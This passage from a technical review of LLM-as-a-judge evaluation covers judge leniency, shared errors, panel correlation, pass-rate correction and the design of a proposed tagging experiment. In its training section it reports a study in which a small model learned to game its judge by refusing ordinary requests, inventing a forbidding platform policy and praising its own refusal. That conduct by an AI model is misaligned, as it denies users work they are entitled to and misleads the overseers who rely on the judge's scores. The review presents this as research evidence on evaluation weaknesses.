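Asking for stricter verdicts is less promising. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a program that never released the memory it used. A model judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1. Tightening the definitions of the scores reduced the judge's exact agreement with reference scores from 46.3% to 44.4%. In a later round, moving the explanation before the score raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. The evidence is weak because this is an increase from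 23 to 28 matches among 54 sets of code, and a model had produced 39 of the reference scores.

According to *Beyond Consensus*, ordinary voting doesn't solve the problem when the judges share the same leniency. Its proposed correction uses answers with known labels to estimate the judges' errors and adjust for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses labeled answers in a similar way to correct an answerer's overall score:

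share correct = (share accepted − false acceptance rate) / (true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate)

The lenient judge from the earlier example accepts 93% of correct answers and 31% of wrong ones. If 900 of 1,000 answers are correct, it accepts 868, of which 31 are wrong. The formula gives the right score, (86.8 − 31) / (93 − 31), or 90%, but those 31 wrong answers are still marked as correct.

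### Which biases highlights could trigger

No one seems to have directly tested whether HoT's tags trigger these biases, so what follows is inference. The closest evidence is an experiment by Cai and colleagues, in which red boxes in pictures made judges accept more wrong answers.

Because tags are a kind of formatting, a judge that favors Markdown might also favor tagged answers. The HoT experiment gives some reason to doubt this. GPT-4o became more lenient with tags and the Gemini judges became stricter, yet in Soumik's test GPT-4o had the weakest preference for Markdown and newer Gemini models strongly preferred it. The comparison is limited because the experiments used different model versions, and a tag that appears as code doesn't look much like a bold heading.

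Tags also resemble citations because they give a statement an apparent source, so they could lead a judge to accept an answer that uses real facts from the question but leaves out the deciding one. A judge that checks only whether the tagged facts are correct is doing much the same task as Arunkumar's judges, which approved most explanations. The 2026 judges' distrust of invented citations might not protect against this error, since HoT's tags usually point to words that do appear in the question.

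Length is a separate risk, because HoT repeats the question before answering it. This could make a judge stricter if it penalizes padding, or more lenient if it favors long answers. Nguyen and colleagues used the same wording in both versions, so their comparison can't measure this effect. A developer could measure it by giving judges the same answer with and without the repeated question.

### Why removing a bias may not improve discrimination

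Suppose correct answers provide one unit more evidence than wrong ones on average, with a standard deviation of one unit in each group, so the judge's d′ is 1. If highlights add the same amount of apparent evidence to every answer, removing them changes only the judge's leniency.

A bias reduces discrimination if it affects some answers more than others for reasons unrelated to correctness. If its effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 units, the total spread rises from 1 to √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12, and d′ falls from 1 to 1 / 1.12 ≈ 0.89. Removing even this fairly large bias would therefore improve discrimination only modestly.

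Removing a bias can make a judge worse. If longer answers are more often correct, a preference for length gives the judge some useful information. Suppose this preference adds 0.3 units more to correct answers than to wrong ones, with the same spread as before. The judge's d′ is then 1.3 / 1.12 ≈ 1.16, and removing the preference lowers it to 1.

In Soumik's results, a judge's bias and accuracy did not always change together. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had to analyse the answers step by step, its preference for Markdown fell by 0.16, but its accuracy on LLMBar stayed at 83.5%. When Claude Sonnet 4 analysed the answers step by step, used a detailed rubric and judged each pair in both orders, its agreement with people on MT-Bench rose from 58.0% to 69.5% of the pairs, but its preference for Markdown also rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73.

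## Why judges miss errors: limited ability and shared mistakes

Even an unbiased judge will accept a wrong answer if it can't detect the error. Without outside evidence, it often has to solve the problem itself, so its judgment can only be as good as its solution. It will also miss errors that it would have made itself. Highlighting the reasoning doesn't fix either problem. A developer can statistically correct a judge's average score, but this requires answers that people have already labeled, and a weak judge reduces the labeling needed by surprisingly little.

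### Solving a problem and checking an answer

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while, but multiplying 83 by 97 takes only a moment. Checking other answers means repeating the original task. If an answerer says a passage describes three field goals, the judge has to read the passage and count them.

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested how well the same models solve questions and judge answers. They had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times, kept the questions it got right only some of the time, and made 350 pairs, each with one correct and one wrong answer. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and had to pick the correct answer. Contradictory verdicts counted as errors. The table shows how often four models solved the questions and how often they judged the pairs correctly.

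| Model | All, solved | All, judged | Maths, solved | Maths, judged | Code, solved | Code, judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% | 58.9% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% | 60.7% | 66.1% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% | 67.9% | 69.6% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% | 37.5% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

(Tan and colleagues give 63.3% for Llama's maths solving, which is impossible with 56 problems. They seem to have swapped it with Llama's score on logic puzzles.)

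Overall, the abilities to solve and to judge were closely linked, but the experiment exaggerates the link. The prompt told each judge to write its own answer before comparing the two it was given, so judging included solving. The percentages for solving and judging also aren't on the same scale. A judge gets a pair right only if its verdict is correct with the answers in either order, so random guessing would score 25%.

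Within each subject, the models' accuracy at judging answers differed from their accuracy at solving problems. On average, they judged 69% of the maths pairs correctly but solved only 56% of the problems. For code, they judged 50% of the pairs correctly and solved 73% of the problems. A judge can sometimes spot a false step in a proof it couldn't have written. But a faulty program may look fine and fail only on an unusual input, and these judges had to find such faults by reading the code.

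The models in the table are from 2024, and newer ones do much better. Tan and colleagues later added OpenAI's o3-mini, which reached 80.9%. But the models being judged have improved too, so developers now need judges for harder questions.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judges decide whether single answers by 39 models were correct, without seeing the right answer. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Larger judges' scores followed the answerers' real accuracy more closely. In a regression that controlled for the similarity between judge and answerer, the coefficient on real accuracy was 0.51 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.86 for Qwen2.5-32B and 1.04 for Qwen2.5-72B.

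Even with a better question, a judge needs the ability to answer it. In Arunkumar's test, Qwen3.8-27B still did far worse than GPT-6 Luna when asked whether the suggested change would work. The question also affected Luna's ratings of an explanation's general quality, which had an AUROC of 0.94 when they came right after this question and 0.89 when Arunkumar asked for them separately.

Ability isn't always enough either, since persuasive explanations misled Cai and colleagues' judges even on questions they could usually answer.

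### When judge and answerer make the same mistakes

Suppose a judge and an answerer each answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and each gets 200 wrong. The judge accepts any answer that matches its own, so it misses an error when both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the judge will miss about 20% of the answerer's 200 errors, or 40. If they tend to get the same questions wrong, it might miss 150.

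| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 160 of 200 (80%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |
| Correct answers accepted | 640 of 800 (80%) | 750 of 800 (94%) |
| Plain accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | 80% | 59% |
| d′ | 1.68 | 0.86 |
| c | 0.00 | −1.10 |

Plain accuracy stays the same because the judge's verdict on a yes-or-no question is right exactly when its own answer is right. Telling the second judge to be stricter wouldn't help much, even though it looks very lenient, because the 150 wrong answers it accepts match its own.

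On questions with many possible answers, two models can be wrong in different ways. The judge then rejects the wrong answer even though its own is also wrong. The damage comes from giving the *same* wrong answer, so Goel and colleagues built a measure of similarity that counts only matching mistakes as agreement. They call it CAPA:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

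Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two models with the same accuracies but independent errors. In the example, independent errors would leave both models right on 640 questions and both wrong on 40, so chance agreement is 68%. With overlapping errors they agree on 90%, which gives a similarity of (0.90 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.69.

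All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this reflects real quality, since strong judges resemble strong answerers. After controlling for the answerers' accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained significant. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% versus 41%).

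These are correlations, and similar models may write in similar ways, so shared mistakes may not explain the whole effect. Choosing a judge from another developer probably helps, but perhaps less each year. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of the trend. The models date from before February 2025, so the trend may have changed since.

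JudgeBench has a more direct example of a model struggling with its own errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 64.3% of GPT-4o's answer pairs correctly, but only 44.8% of its own. The benchmark's design partly explains this gap, because the pairs come from questions that the model writing them answers inconsistently. A developer who asks a model to check its own work faces much the same problem.

### Why panels add few independent votes

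If one judge shares the answerer's mistakes, a developer might ask several judges and take a vote. This works well when their errors are independent. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of *r*, the panel is worth only

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies this to a panel of nine judges classifying texts, with labels that include "contradiction". The average correlation, *r*, was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the number of independent votes can't exceed 1 / *r*, about 2.6 here.

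All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. No way of counting votes can correct these errors, because no judge gave the right answer. Some of the 51 items may have had doubtful labels, but the judges also shared a tendency to call something a contradiction when it wasn't, which accounted for about half of the confusions on these items.

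*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also reports shared mistakes between different kinds of judge: language models and decision models, which give probabilities instead of written verdicts. On the 92 errors one decision model made about health answers, three language models gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time. The expected rate would have been 27.5% if their errors were independent. In another comparison, the three models' median verdict repeated 73 of a decision model's 84 confident errors.

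In one set of comparisons, the panel's median verdict never beat the most accurate single judge, and on one dataset it was 12.8 points worse. That test is somewhat unfair to the panel, because the researchers picked the best judge after seeing the results. But a developer who already knows which judge is best has little reason to combine its verdicts with those of weaker judges that make the same mistakes. Checking answers with a program or against a source document is more likely to add independent information.

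### Correcting a pass rate

A developer who only wants to know how often an answerer is right doesn't need every verdict to be correct. The share of answers a judge accepts depends on its two error rates:

share accepted = true acceptance rate × share correct + false acceptance rate × (1 − share correct)

Solving this for the share correct gives the correction formula introduced earlier.

In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which covers questions about legislation, people judged 72.0% of GPT-4o's answers correct, while a model judge accepted 62.1%. The judge's true acceptance rate was 85.0% (it accepted 61.2 of the 72.0 percentage points of correct answers), and its false acceptance rate was 3.2% (0.9 of the 28.0 points of wrong ones). It was often too strict with correct answers that lacked detail.

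Suppose the same judge accepts 70% of a second model's answers. The corrected estimate is

(70 − 3.2) / (85.0 − 3.2) ≈ 82%

This assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both models. Goel and colleagues' results make that doubtful if one model is more like the judge than the other. The individual verdicts also stay the same, so the judge would still reject 108 correct answers and accept nine wrong ones out of 1,000 from GPT-4o.

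The judge agreed with the people on 88.3% of the answers, even though its pass rate was almost ten points too low. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows how both can be true. If a judge agrees with the truth on 88.3% of answers, its pass rate can be wrong by up to 11.7 points in either direction. Without further assumptions, uncorrected scores can reliably rank two models only if their true pass rates differ by more than 23.4 points.

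A judge can rank a worse model above a better one. Suppose it answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and marks other models by its own answers. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. The judge agrees with A on 95 questions, including 15 that both get wrong, but with B on only 85, so it gives A the higher score. By contrast, when Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that was only 60% accurate but made random errors, it ranked real models almost perfectly.

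The correction is also unreliable with few human labels. If people had checked only 100 of the legal answers, about 28 would have been wrong, and the judge would have accepted perhaps one of those. The 95% interval for its false acceptance rate would run from about 0.6% to 18%. Even with the other figures fixed, the corrected share for GPT-4o could range from 66% to 73%.

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem by estimating the answerer's failure rate and the judge's error rates together. They use the labeled answers to set a plausible range for each error rate and keep the estimates within it. This can introduce a small bias but makes the result vary less. The mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with other methods. Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately lowered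 it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative.

### How many labels a judge can save

Another way to correct a judge, called prediction-powered inference, is to have it assess many answers and have people label a small random sample of them. The developer takes the judge's average verdict and adds the average difference between the true labels and the judge's verdicts in the sample. This method doesn't need separate error rates, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* derives conditions under which it gives more precise estimates than the error-rate correction.

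Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on how many human labels a method can save by combining them with a model judge's verdicts. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, the method can at best halve the number of labels needed, however many answers the judge evaluates. The theorem assumes that labels and verdicts are both yes or no, that people label a random sample, that the estimate is unbiased, and that the judge is right at least half the time. It also assumes that the method uses the verdicts but not the content of the questions.

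An example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are correct and the judge is right about 90% of the 1,000. The most useful judge with that accuracy makes all 100 of its mistakes on correct answers. It accepts 800 answers, all correct, and rejects 200, half of which are correct.

The number of labels needed is proportional to the variance of the labels. Without the judge, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With the judge, the labels of the 800 accepted answers have no variance, while each of the 200 rejected answers is equally likely to be right or wrong, which gives a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The average over all 1,000 answers is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Without the judge, we would therefore need 0.09 / 0.05 = 1.8 times as many labels.

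Dorner and colleagues prove the general result with calculus, but there is a shorter argument. Let *b* be the share of answers that are correct. The judge divides the answers into an accepted group and a rejected group. In each group, let *m* be the share of correct or incorrect answers, whichever is smaller. The variance of correctness within the group is *m*(1 − *m*), which is at least *m*/2 because *m* is at most one half.

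If most accepted answers are correct and most rejected ones are wrong, the less common answers in each group are the judge's mistakes. They make up at least 1 − *b* of all answers, because the judge is no more accurate than the answerer. If most answers in both groups are correct, the less common ones are the answerer's mistakes, which make up exactly 1 − *b* of all answers. The assumptions about accuracy rule out the other combinations. In both cases, the remaining variance is at least (1 − *b*)/2. The original variance was *b*(1 − *b*), which is less than 1 − *b*, so more than half of it remains.

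In practice, the saving is often smaller. On MMLU, Dorner and colleagues found a factor above two only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the factor came close to two for some models but never reached it. When they estimated each of MMLU's 57 subjects separately, with Claude judging the weaker GPT-4, the factor was above two in only six subjects.

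Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helps a little, but Dorner and colleagues prove that the same limit still applies to prediction-powered inference. A judge more accurate than the answerer can save more. If it makes half as many errors, the limit rises from two to four. The theorem therefore matters most for new models that may be better than any available judge, and least for tasks where checking is much easier than solving. It may also not apply to Shen and colleagues' method, because their estimates may be biased.

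### More reasoning and training

The surest way to catch more errors is to use a judge that is better at the task. Letting a given model reason longer often helps too. JudgeBench includes o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort.

| Type of question | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 63.0% | 62.3% | 67.5% |
| Logic puzzles | 69.4% | 86.7% | 89.8% |
| Maths | 83.9% | 85.7% | 87.5% |
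| Code | 83.3% | 92.9% | 100.0% |
| All | 70.6% | 76.6% | 80.9% |

Reasoning helped most with logic puzzles and code, where the judge can work out the answer from what it has been given. It helped much less with academic knowledge, since a model can't deduce a fact it never learned. The perfect score on code comes from only 42 pairs.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models to score answers to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the standard for a good verdict. They first trained the small models to imitate its reasoning and scores, then used reinforcement learning to reward them more the closer their scores were to those of gpt-oss-120b.

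The 8-billion-parameter judge agreed more closely with gpt-oss-120b when it reasoned longer. Krippendorff's alpha, the measure of agreement, was 0.80 at low reasoning effort (43 tokens on average), 0.86 at medium (200 tokens) and 0.89 at high (982 tokens). The step from medium to high brought a smaller gain and took nearly five times as much text. In a separate test of comparing answers, reasoning raised the trained judge's accuracy from 90.0% to 94.8%, roughly halving its errors.

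Reinforcement learning contributed little. Liu and colleagues report that, after the imitation stage, it mainly reduced badly formatted output from 5–10% of cases to less than 1%. Without the imitation stage, the 8-billion-parameter judge reached only 0.86. Training on gpt-oss-120b's scores had a much larger effect, raising agreement from 0.42 to 0.88 for a 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason. Some of that gain may come from learning how leniently gpt-oss-120b scores rather than learning to find errors.

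Liu and colleagues then trained answerers using their judges' scores as rewards. Answerers trained with judges that didn't reason soon learned to get top scores from their own judge, but gpt-oss-120b scored them poorly. Those trained with reasoning judges scored well with both their own judge and gpt-oss-120b, but the best-scoring ones hadn't become more helpful. A small Llama model had learned to refuse requests, invent a policy that forbade them, and add a note praising its refusal. When a user asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it replied that platform policy did not allow essays.

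This trick fooled gpt-oss-120b even after Liu and colleagues rewrote the judge's prompt to warn against it. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred the small model's answers to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time on a creative-writing benchmark. The small judge had learned from gpt-oss-120b, which has the same developer as GPT-4.1, so these judges may well share weaknesses. High agreement on a fixed test did not reveal that an answerer could exploit them.

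JudgeBench includes judges trained by other groups, with mixed results. Skywork's training raised Llama 3.1 8B from 40.9% to 53.4% and the 70-billion-parameter version from 52.3% to 57.4%. A reward model, which gives each answer a score instead of writing a verdict, reached 62.3% with the same 8-billion-parameter base. But a reward model scores each answer separately, so its preference can't change when the order of the answers does. It would get 50% by guessing, compared with 25% for a judge that guesses at random each time. On code, four of the five reward models that Tan and colleagues tested scored exactly 50%.

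### Judging an answer claim by claim

A judge can also split an answer into separate claims and check each one. Omissions can be easier to miss this way than when judging the whole answer at once, because the list of claims doesn't include what the answer left out.

*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compared four ways of checking an answer against a reference. The judge either assessed the whole answer with a list of criteria, split only the answer into claims, split only the reference into claims and looked for each one in the answer, or split both. It then labeled the answer supported, partially supported or unsupported. The table gives the average accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite on 400 answers from each dataset.

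| What the judge split into claims | TruthfulQA | ASQA | QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.6% | 75.6% | 99.4% |
| The answer | 97.2% | 63.1% | 95.2% |
| The reference | 97.1% | 92.5% | 99.6% |
| Both | 97.6% | 81.9% | 98.8% |

Splitting the answer helped slightly on TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers contradict the reference. In ASQA and QAMPARI, the faulty answers were incomplete. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete ASQA answers when it split the answer, compared with 87% when it split the reference. Asking explicitly for completeness didn't close the gap between splitting the answer and judging it whole. On ASQA, splitting the reference used 28% to 29% more tokens than judging the whole answer. Splitting both used over 70% more and did worse than splitting the reference alone.

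These figures come from a test that favours the reference method. Zhang made the incomplete answers by keeping half of the items in the benchmark's list of answers, so checking against the reference item by item was almost exactly the right way to catch them. The complete answers copied the reference word for word. When models wrote the answers instead, judges that split the reference into items accepted only 16% to 38% of the answers meant to be complete, although some of those answers may have left something out.

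Which method did best also depended on what counted as correct. Zhang labeled 60 answers by hand and accepted nine that were true but didn't cover everything in the reference. By these labels, splitting the answer did slightly better than the other methods for all three judges, and splitting the reference did worst. The methods differed by only a few answers, but a developer evidently has to decide whether an omission counts as an error before choosing a method.

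Another option is to use a separate judge for each type of error. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) uses one judge for the final answer and four for different kinds of faulty step. Their verdicts agreed closely with people's, with an F1 score of 0.93 out of 1. (F1 combines the share of a judge's detections that are right with the share of cases it detects.) Each judge has less to overlook because its question is narrow, but someone has to know in advance which kinds of error to look for.

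Splitting an answer doesn't give the judge knowledge it lacks. When Zhang removed the reference for a sample of 40 TruthfulQA answers, accuracy fell to between 55% and 75%. The task's wording probably caused part of that drop, since a judge can reasonably mark an answer as unsupported when there is no reference.

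## An experiment that could show a gain in verification accuracy

Highlights can't give a judge information it lacks, but they might help it use the information it has. Nguyen and colleagues' test couldn't settle this because it used only 250 wrong answers, one kind of tag and judges that are now out of date. In the study proposed here, as in theirs, each judge evaluates the same answers with and without tags. The new study adds controls to separate the possible causes of a change, and it uses enough answers to detect a gain of three percentage points in the share of wrong answers a judge rejects.

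### Six versions of every answer

The judge always sees the original question, and the wording of the answer never changes.

| Version | What follows the original question |
|---|---|
| Plain | The answer |
| Repeated question | An exact copy of the question, then the answer |
| Answerer's tags | The same copy and answer, with the answerer's own tags |
| Random tags | The same copy and answer, with the answerer's tags moved to random phrases |
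| Independent tags | The same copy and answer, with tags by another model |
| Checked tags | The independent tags, each marked with the result of an outside check |

A program copies the question, because answerers sometimes change a number when they copy it themselves. If the answer relies on the changed number, that error stays in all six versions.

For the random version, a program moves each tag to another phrase of about the same length, without splitting a word or a number. Nguyen and colleagues scrambled tags only in the worked examples, whereas scrambling the finished text tests how misplaced tags affect a reader.

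Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, give a good reason to include random tags. They gave old and new versions of the same judges extra facts about research proposals to see whether the versions' scores would converge. Irrelevant facts in the same format narrowed the gap by 0.11 to 0.17 standard deviations, slightly more than the real facts did. Without that control, they would have attributed an effect of the format to the content of the facts.

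A model from another developer, about as capable as the answerer, adds the independent tags. It tags the question before it sees the answer, then adds matching tags to the answer. If the answer leaves out a tagged fact, that tag has no match, which might alert the judge to the omission. This model can't also be a judge, because it would get two attempts at the same problem.

For the checked version, a program redoes each calculation, and a stronger model compares each tagged statement with the source. Each tag is then labeled "confirmed" or "contradicted". The check skips the final answer, because marking it would give the judge the verdict. Earlier experiments suggest this kind of information helps, so the checked version also serves as a positive control. If it has no effect, the study probably couldn't have detected a benefit from ordinary tags either.

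All four tagged versions come with the same short explanation that numbered tags link phrases in the answer to phrases in the question, and that some tags may be missing or misplaced. Khan and colleagues' judge ignored tags until the prompt explained them. The checked version needs one more sentence about the two marks.

| Comparison | What a difference would rule out |
|---|---|
| Repeated question and plain | Length and repetition have no effect |
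| Answerer's tags and repeated question | The whole effect comes from reading the question twice |
| Answerer's tags and random tags | Tags have the same effect wherever they are |
| Independent tags and answerer's tags | It doesn't matter who chooses the facts |
| Checked tags and independent tags | The results of the check add nothing to the links |

The main comparison is between the tagged version and the repeated question. It isn't perfect, because the tagged version's prompt also contains the explanation, but the random version's prompt contains it too.

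### Choosing the answers

The study needs about 2,000 wrong answers and 2,000 correct ones. Five models of different ability write them using the HoT prompt. The errors are the models' own, because errors that researchers insert can clash with the surrounding text, which makes them easier to catch.

Half of the questions are maths and logic problems with several steps, and half are about long documents, where tags are more likely to save the judge from searching. The problems come from newly written templates, and the documents date from after the release of the newest judge. Asking the judges whether they recognise a text wouldn't reliably show whether they had seen it before. In Zhang and Yang's experiment, Gemma 3 claimed to recognise proposals it couldn't then identify 36% of the time.

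A program labels the maths and logic answers. Two experts independently label each answer about a document, and the researchers drop any answer if the experts still disagree after discussing it. Losing a few difficult cases is better than marking a judge's correct verdict wrong because of a mistake in the answer key.

Nguyen and colleagues used a model to sort the errors in some of their answers into four types: contradicting a fact in the question, ignoring an important fact, calculating wrongly and reasoning wrongly. The model looked for only two of these types in each dataset. In the new study, two people sort all the wrong answers without seeing any verdicts. They add a fifth type for answers to a different question from the one asked, such as the Bavarian uprising answer.

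With 400 wrong answers of each type, the researchers can test whether tags help with some errors and not others. This matters because a judge's error rates are rarely the same across all its material, as Shen and colleagues point out. The types aren't equally common in practice, so the researchers should also report an average weighted by how often each one occurs.

### Choosing and running the judges

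Six current models serve as judges, two from each of three developers. In each pair, one model is weaker than most of the answering models and the other is stronger than all of them. The judges reason before each verdict in the main experiment, then repeat the task without reasoning, because a judge that reasons may solve the problem itself and give little attention to the tags.

The researchers record the exact version of each judge and don't change it during the study. When Zhang and Yang replaced Mistral Small 3.1 with version 3.2, the new judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments were still specific to each proposal. An unnoticed update halfway through could easily affect the results more than the tags do. For the same reason, the researchers mix the six versions together in random order and start a new conversation for every verdict.

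Each judge evaluates every version three times, and the majority verdict counts. It evaluates the plain version another three times, so the researchers can compare two sets of verdicts on identical text. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of null test. If the experiment shows a gain in accuracy from one set to the other, something is wrong with the method.

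This makes 21 runs of 4,000 answers for each of six judges, or 504,000 verdicts with reasoning and the same number without. With a smaller budget, the experiment could limit the verdicts without reasoning to the plain, repeated and answerer's-tags versions.

The judge answers "correct" or "incorrect", then states how confident it is. Half of the prompts list "incorrect" first. The researchers should decide in advance how a program will extract the verdict from the judge's reply, because this choice can greatly affect measured accuracy. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule for extracting answers from one model's output, and the model's measured accuracy on GSM8K rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

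The researchers report the true and false acceptance rates, balanced accuracy, d′ and c for every judge and version. They use the confidence ratings to check the assumption behind d′ that the two bell curves are equally wide.

### Comparing verdicts on the same answers

Suppose a judge gives these verdicts on the 2,000 wrong answers.

| | Rejected with tags | Accepted with tags |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected without tags | 1,180 | 120 |
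| Accepted without tags | 180 | 520 |

The judge rejects 1,300 of the wrong answers without tags (65%) and 1,360 with them (68%). It gives the same verdict both times on 1,700 answers, so only the other 300 provide evidence about which version is better. Among those, adding tags corrects 180 verdicts and makes 120 wrong. If tags had no effect, we would expect about 150 of each.

McNemar's test measures how surprising this imbalance is:

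(180 − 120)² / (180 + 120) = 12

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. For a value of 12, the probability that chance alone would produce an imbalance at least this large is about 0.0005.

Analyzing the verdicts as pairs makes the estimate more precise. The 95% margin for the three-point gain is ±1.7 points, compared with ±2.9 if the researchers treated the verdicts as coming from two unrelated sets of answers. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) found a similar advantage in 40 comparisons between language models, where the paired test typically needed less than half as many questions as a common formula for unrelated samples called for.

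The researchers run the same test on the correct answers, where a verdict improves if the judge accepts an answer it had rejected. McNemar's test doesn't work for d′, c or balanced accuracy, since each combines results from correct and incorrect answers. For these, the researchers can use the bootstrap, which draws thousands of new samples of questions from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the difference between versions each time. The middle 95% of these differences gives a confidence interval.

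A gain on wrong answers counts as better verification only if d′ also rises. Otherwise the tags may just have made the judge stricter.

### How many answers the study needs

The number of wrong answers needed depends on the gain the researchers want to detect, δ, and the share of verdicts that tags change in either direction, *p*:

*n* = [z(97.5%) + z(80%)]² × *p* / δ²

The first z value, 1.96, sets the usual 5% threshold for significance. The second, 0.84, gives the study 80% power, which means that it would detect a real gain of size δ four times out of five. If tags change 15% of the verdicts and the real gain is three points,

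*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15 / 0.03² ≈ 1,300

The table gives the number of wrong answers needed under other assumptions.

| Gain to detect | 10% of verdicts change | 15% change | 20% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 872 | 1,308 | 1,744 |
| 5 points | 314 | 471 | 628 |
| 7 points | 160 | 240 | 320 |

The formula also gives the smallest gain that a study of a given size can reliably detect. With 250 wrong answers, as in the HoT experiment, it is

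2.80 × √(0.15 / 250) ≈ 6.9 points

A smaller gain might still reach significance, but the study would miss it more than a fifth of the time. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) shows how little a near-zero difference can mean. Two methods of answering questions about videos had different results on 35 of 200 questions, with 18 in favour of one and 17 in favour of the other. A test of that size can reliably detect only differences of at least 8.3 points, so the methods may still differ in accuracy.

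The figure of 15% is a reasonable guess. In 1,707 comparisons between original and compressed language models, Singh found that the two typically differed in correctness on 12% of questions. Those models were answering questions rather than judging answers, so the rate for judges may be higher or lower. A pilot with a few hundred other answers would measure the real figure for each judge. It would also show whether the questions are hard enough, since tags can't help much if a judge already rejects 97% of the wrong answers.

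Standard software can give about half the required sample size in this calculation if the user applies a common adjustment for paired data to its output. Kotawala worked through a comparison that needed 1,028 questions, but three widely used formulas and programs gave 515 after the adjustment. This happens because the adjustment corrects the variation for one model instead of the difference between two.

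Testing six judges gives six chances to find a gain by luck. If tags had no effect on any judge and the tests were independent, at least one result would be significant about 26% of the time. Holm's method limits this risk to 5%. The researchers rank the six results from most to least significant. The first must have a p-value below 0.05 / 6, the second below 0.05 / 5 and so on, and they stop at the first result that fails. To keep 80% power under the strictest threshold, the study needs about 2,020 wrong answers instead of 1,300, which is the main reason for choosing 2,000.

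These six tests compare the answerer's tags with the repeated question on wrong answers. The researchers treat the other comparisons as secondary and apply the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings among significant results. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, applies either method to every comparison, so users can't correct for only the comparisons they chose to report.

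With 2,000 answers of each kind, the smallest reliably detectable change is about 1.7 points for balanced accuracy and 0.14 for the d′ of the neutral judge in the earlier example. If tags raised this judge's rejection rate for wrong answers by three points and didn't affect its verdicts on correct ones, d′ would rise by about 0.13. The study would have roughly 70% power to detect that rise, before any correction for multiple tests. For each type of error, with 400 wrong answers, it could reliably detect only gains of 5.4 points or more. A finding that tags help with one type would therefore be more convincing than a failure to find an effect.

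### When answers are related

The calculation assumes that each answer provides independent evidence, but two answers to the same question don't, because tags on the same overlooked fact may mislead the judge both times. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives formulas that allow for both pairing and related questions. Ignoring this dependence can make results look far too certain. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites an estimate that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small.

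Using one answer per question avoids the most obvious problem. But questions about the same document may still be related, as may problems made from the same template. If each group contains *m* wrong answers and their changes in verdict have an average correlation of *r*, the required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

With three wrong answers per document and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.2, so the required number of wrong answers rises from 2,000 to 2,400. Even a tiny correlation matters when groups are large. Kotawala examined two models on a benchmark with 14 subjects and about 859 questions per subject. A correlation of 0.036 within subjects raised the required number of questions from 432 to 13,621.

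Using a different document for each question would be statistically simplest but would give the experts much more to read. A reasonable compromise is to allow three questions per document and increase the sample. The bootstrap should draw whole documents and templates, with all their answers and runs, instead of individual answers. The researchers should also use a paired test that accounts for related answers, since the ordinary McNemar test doesn't.

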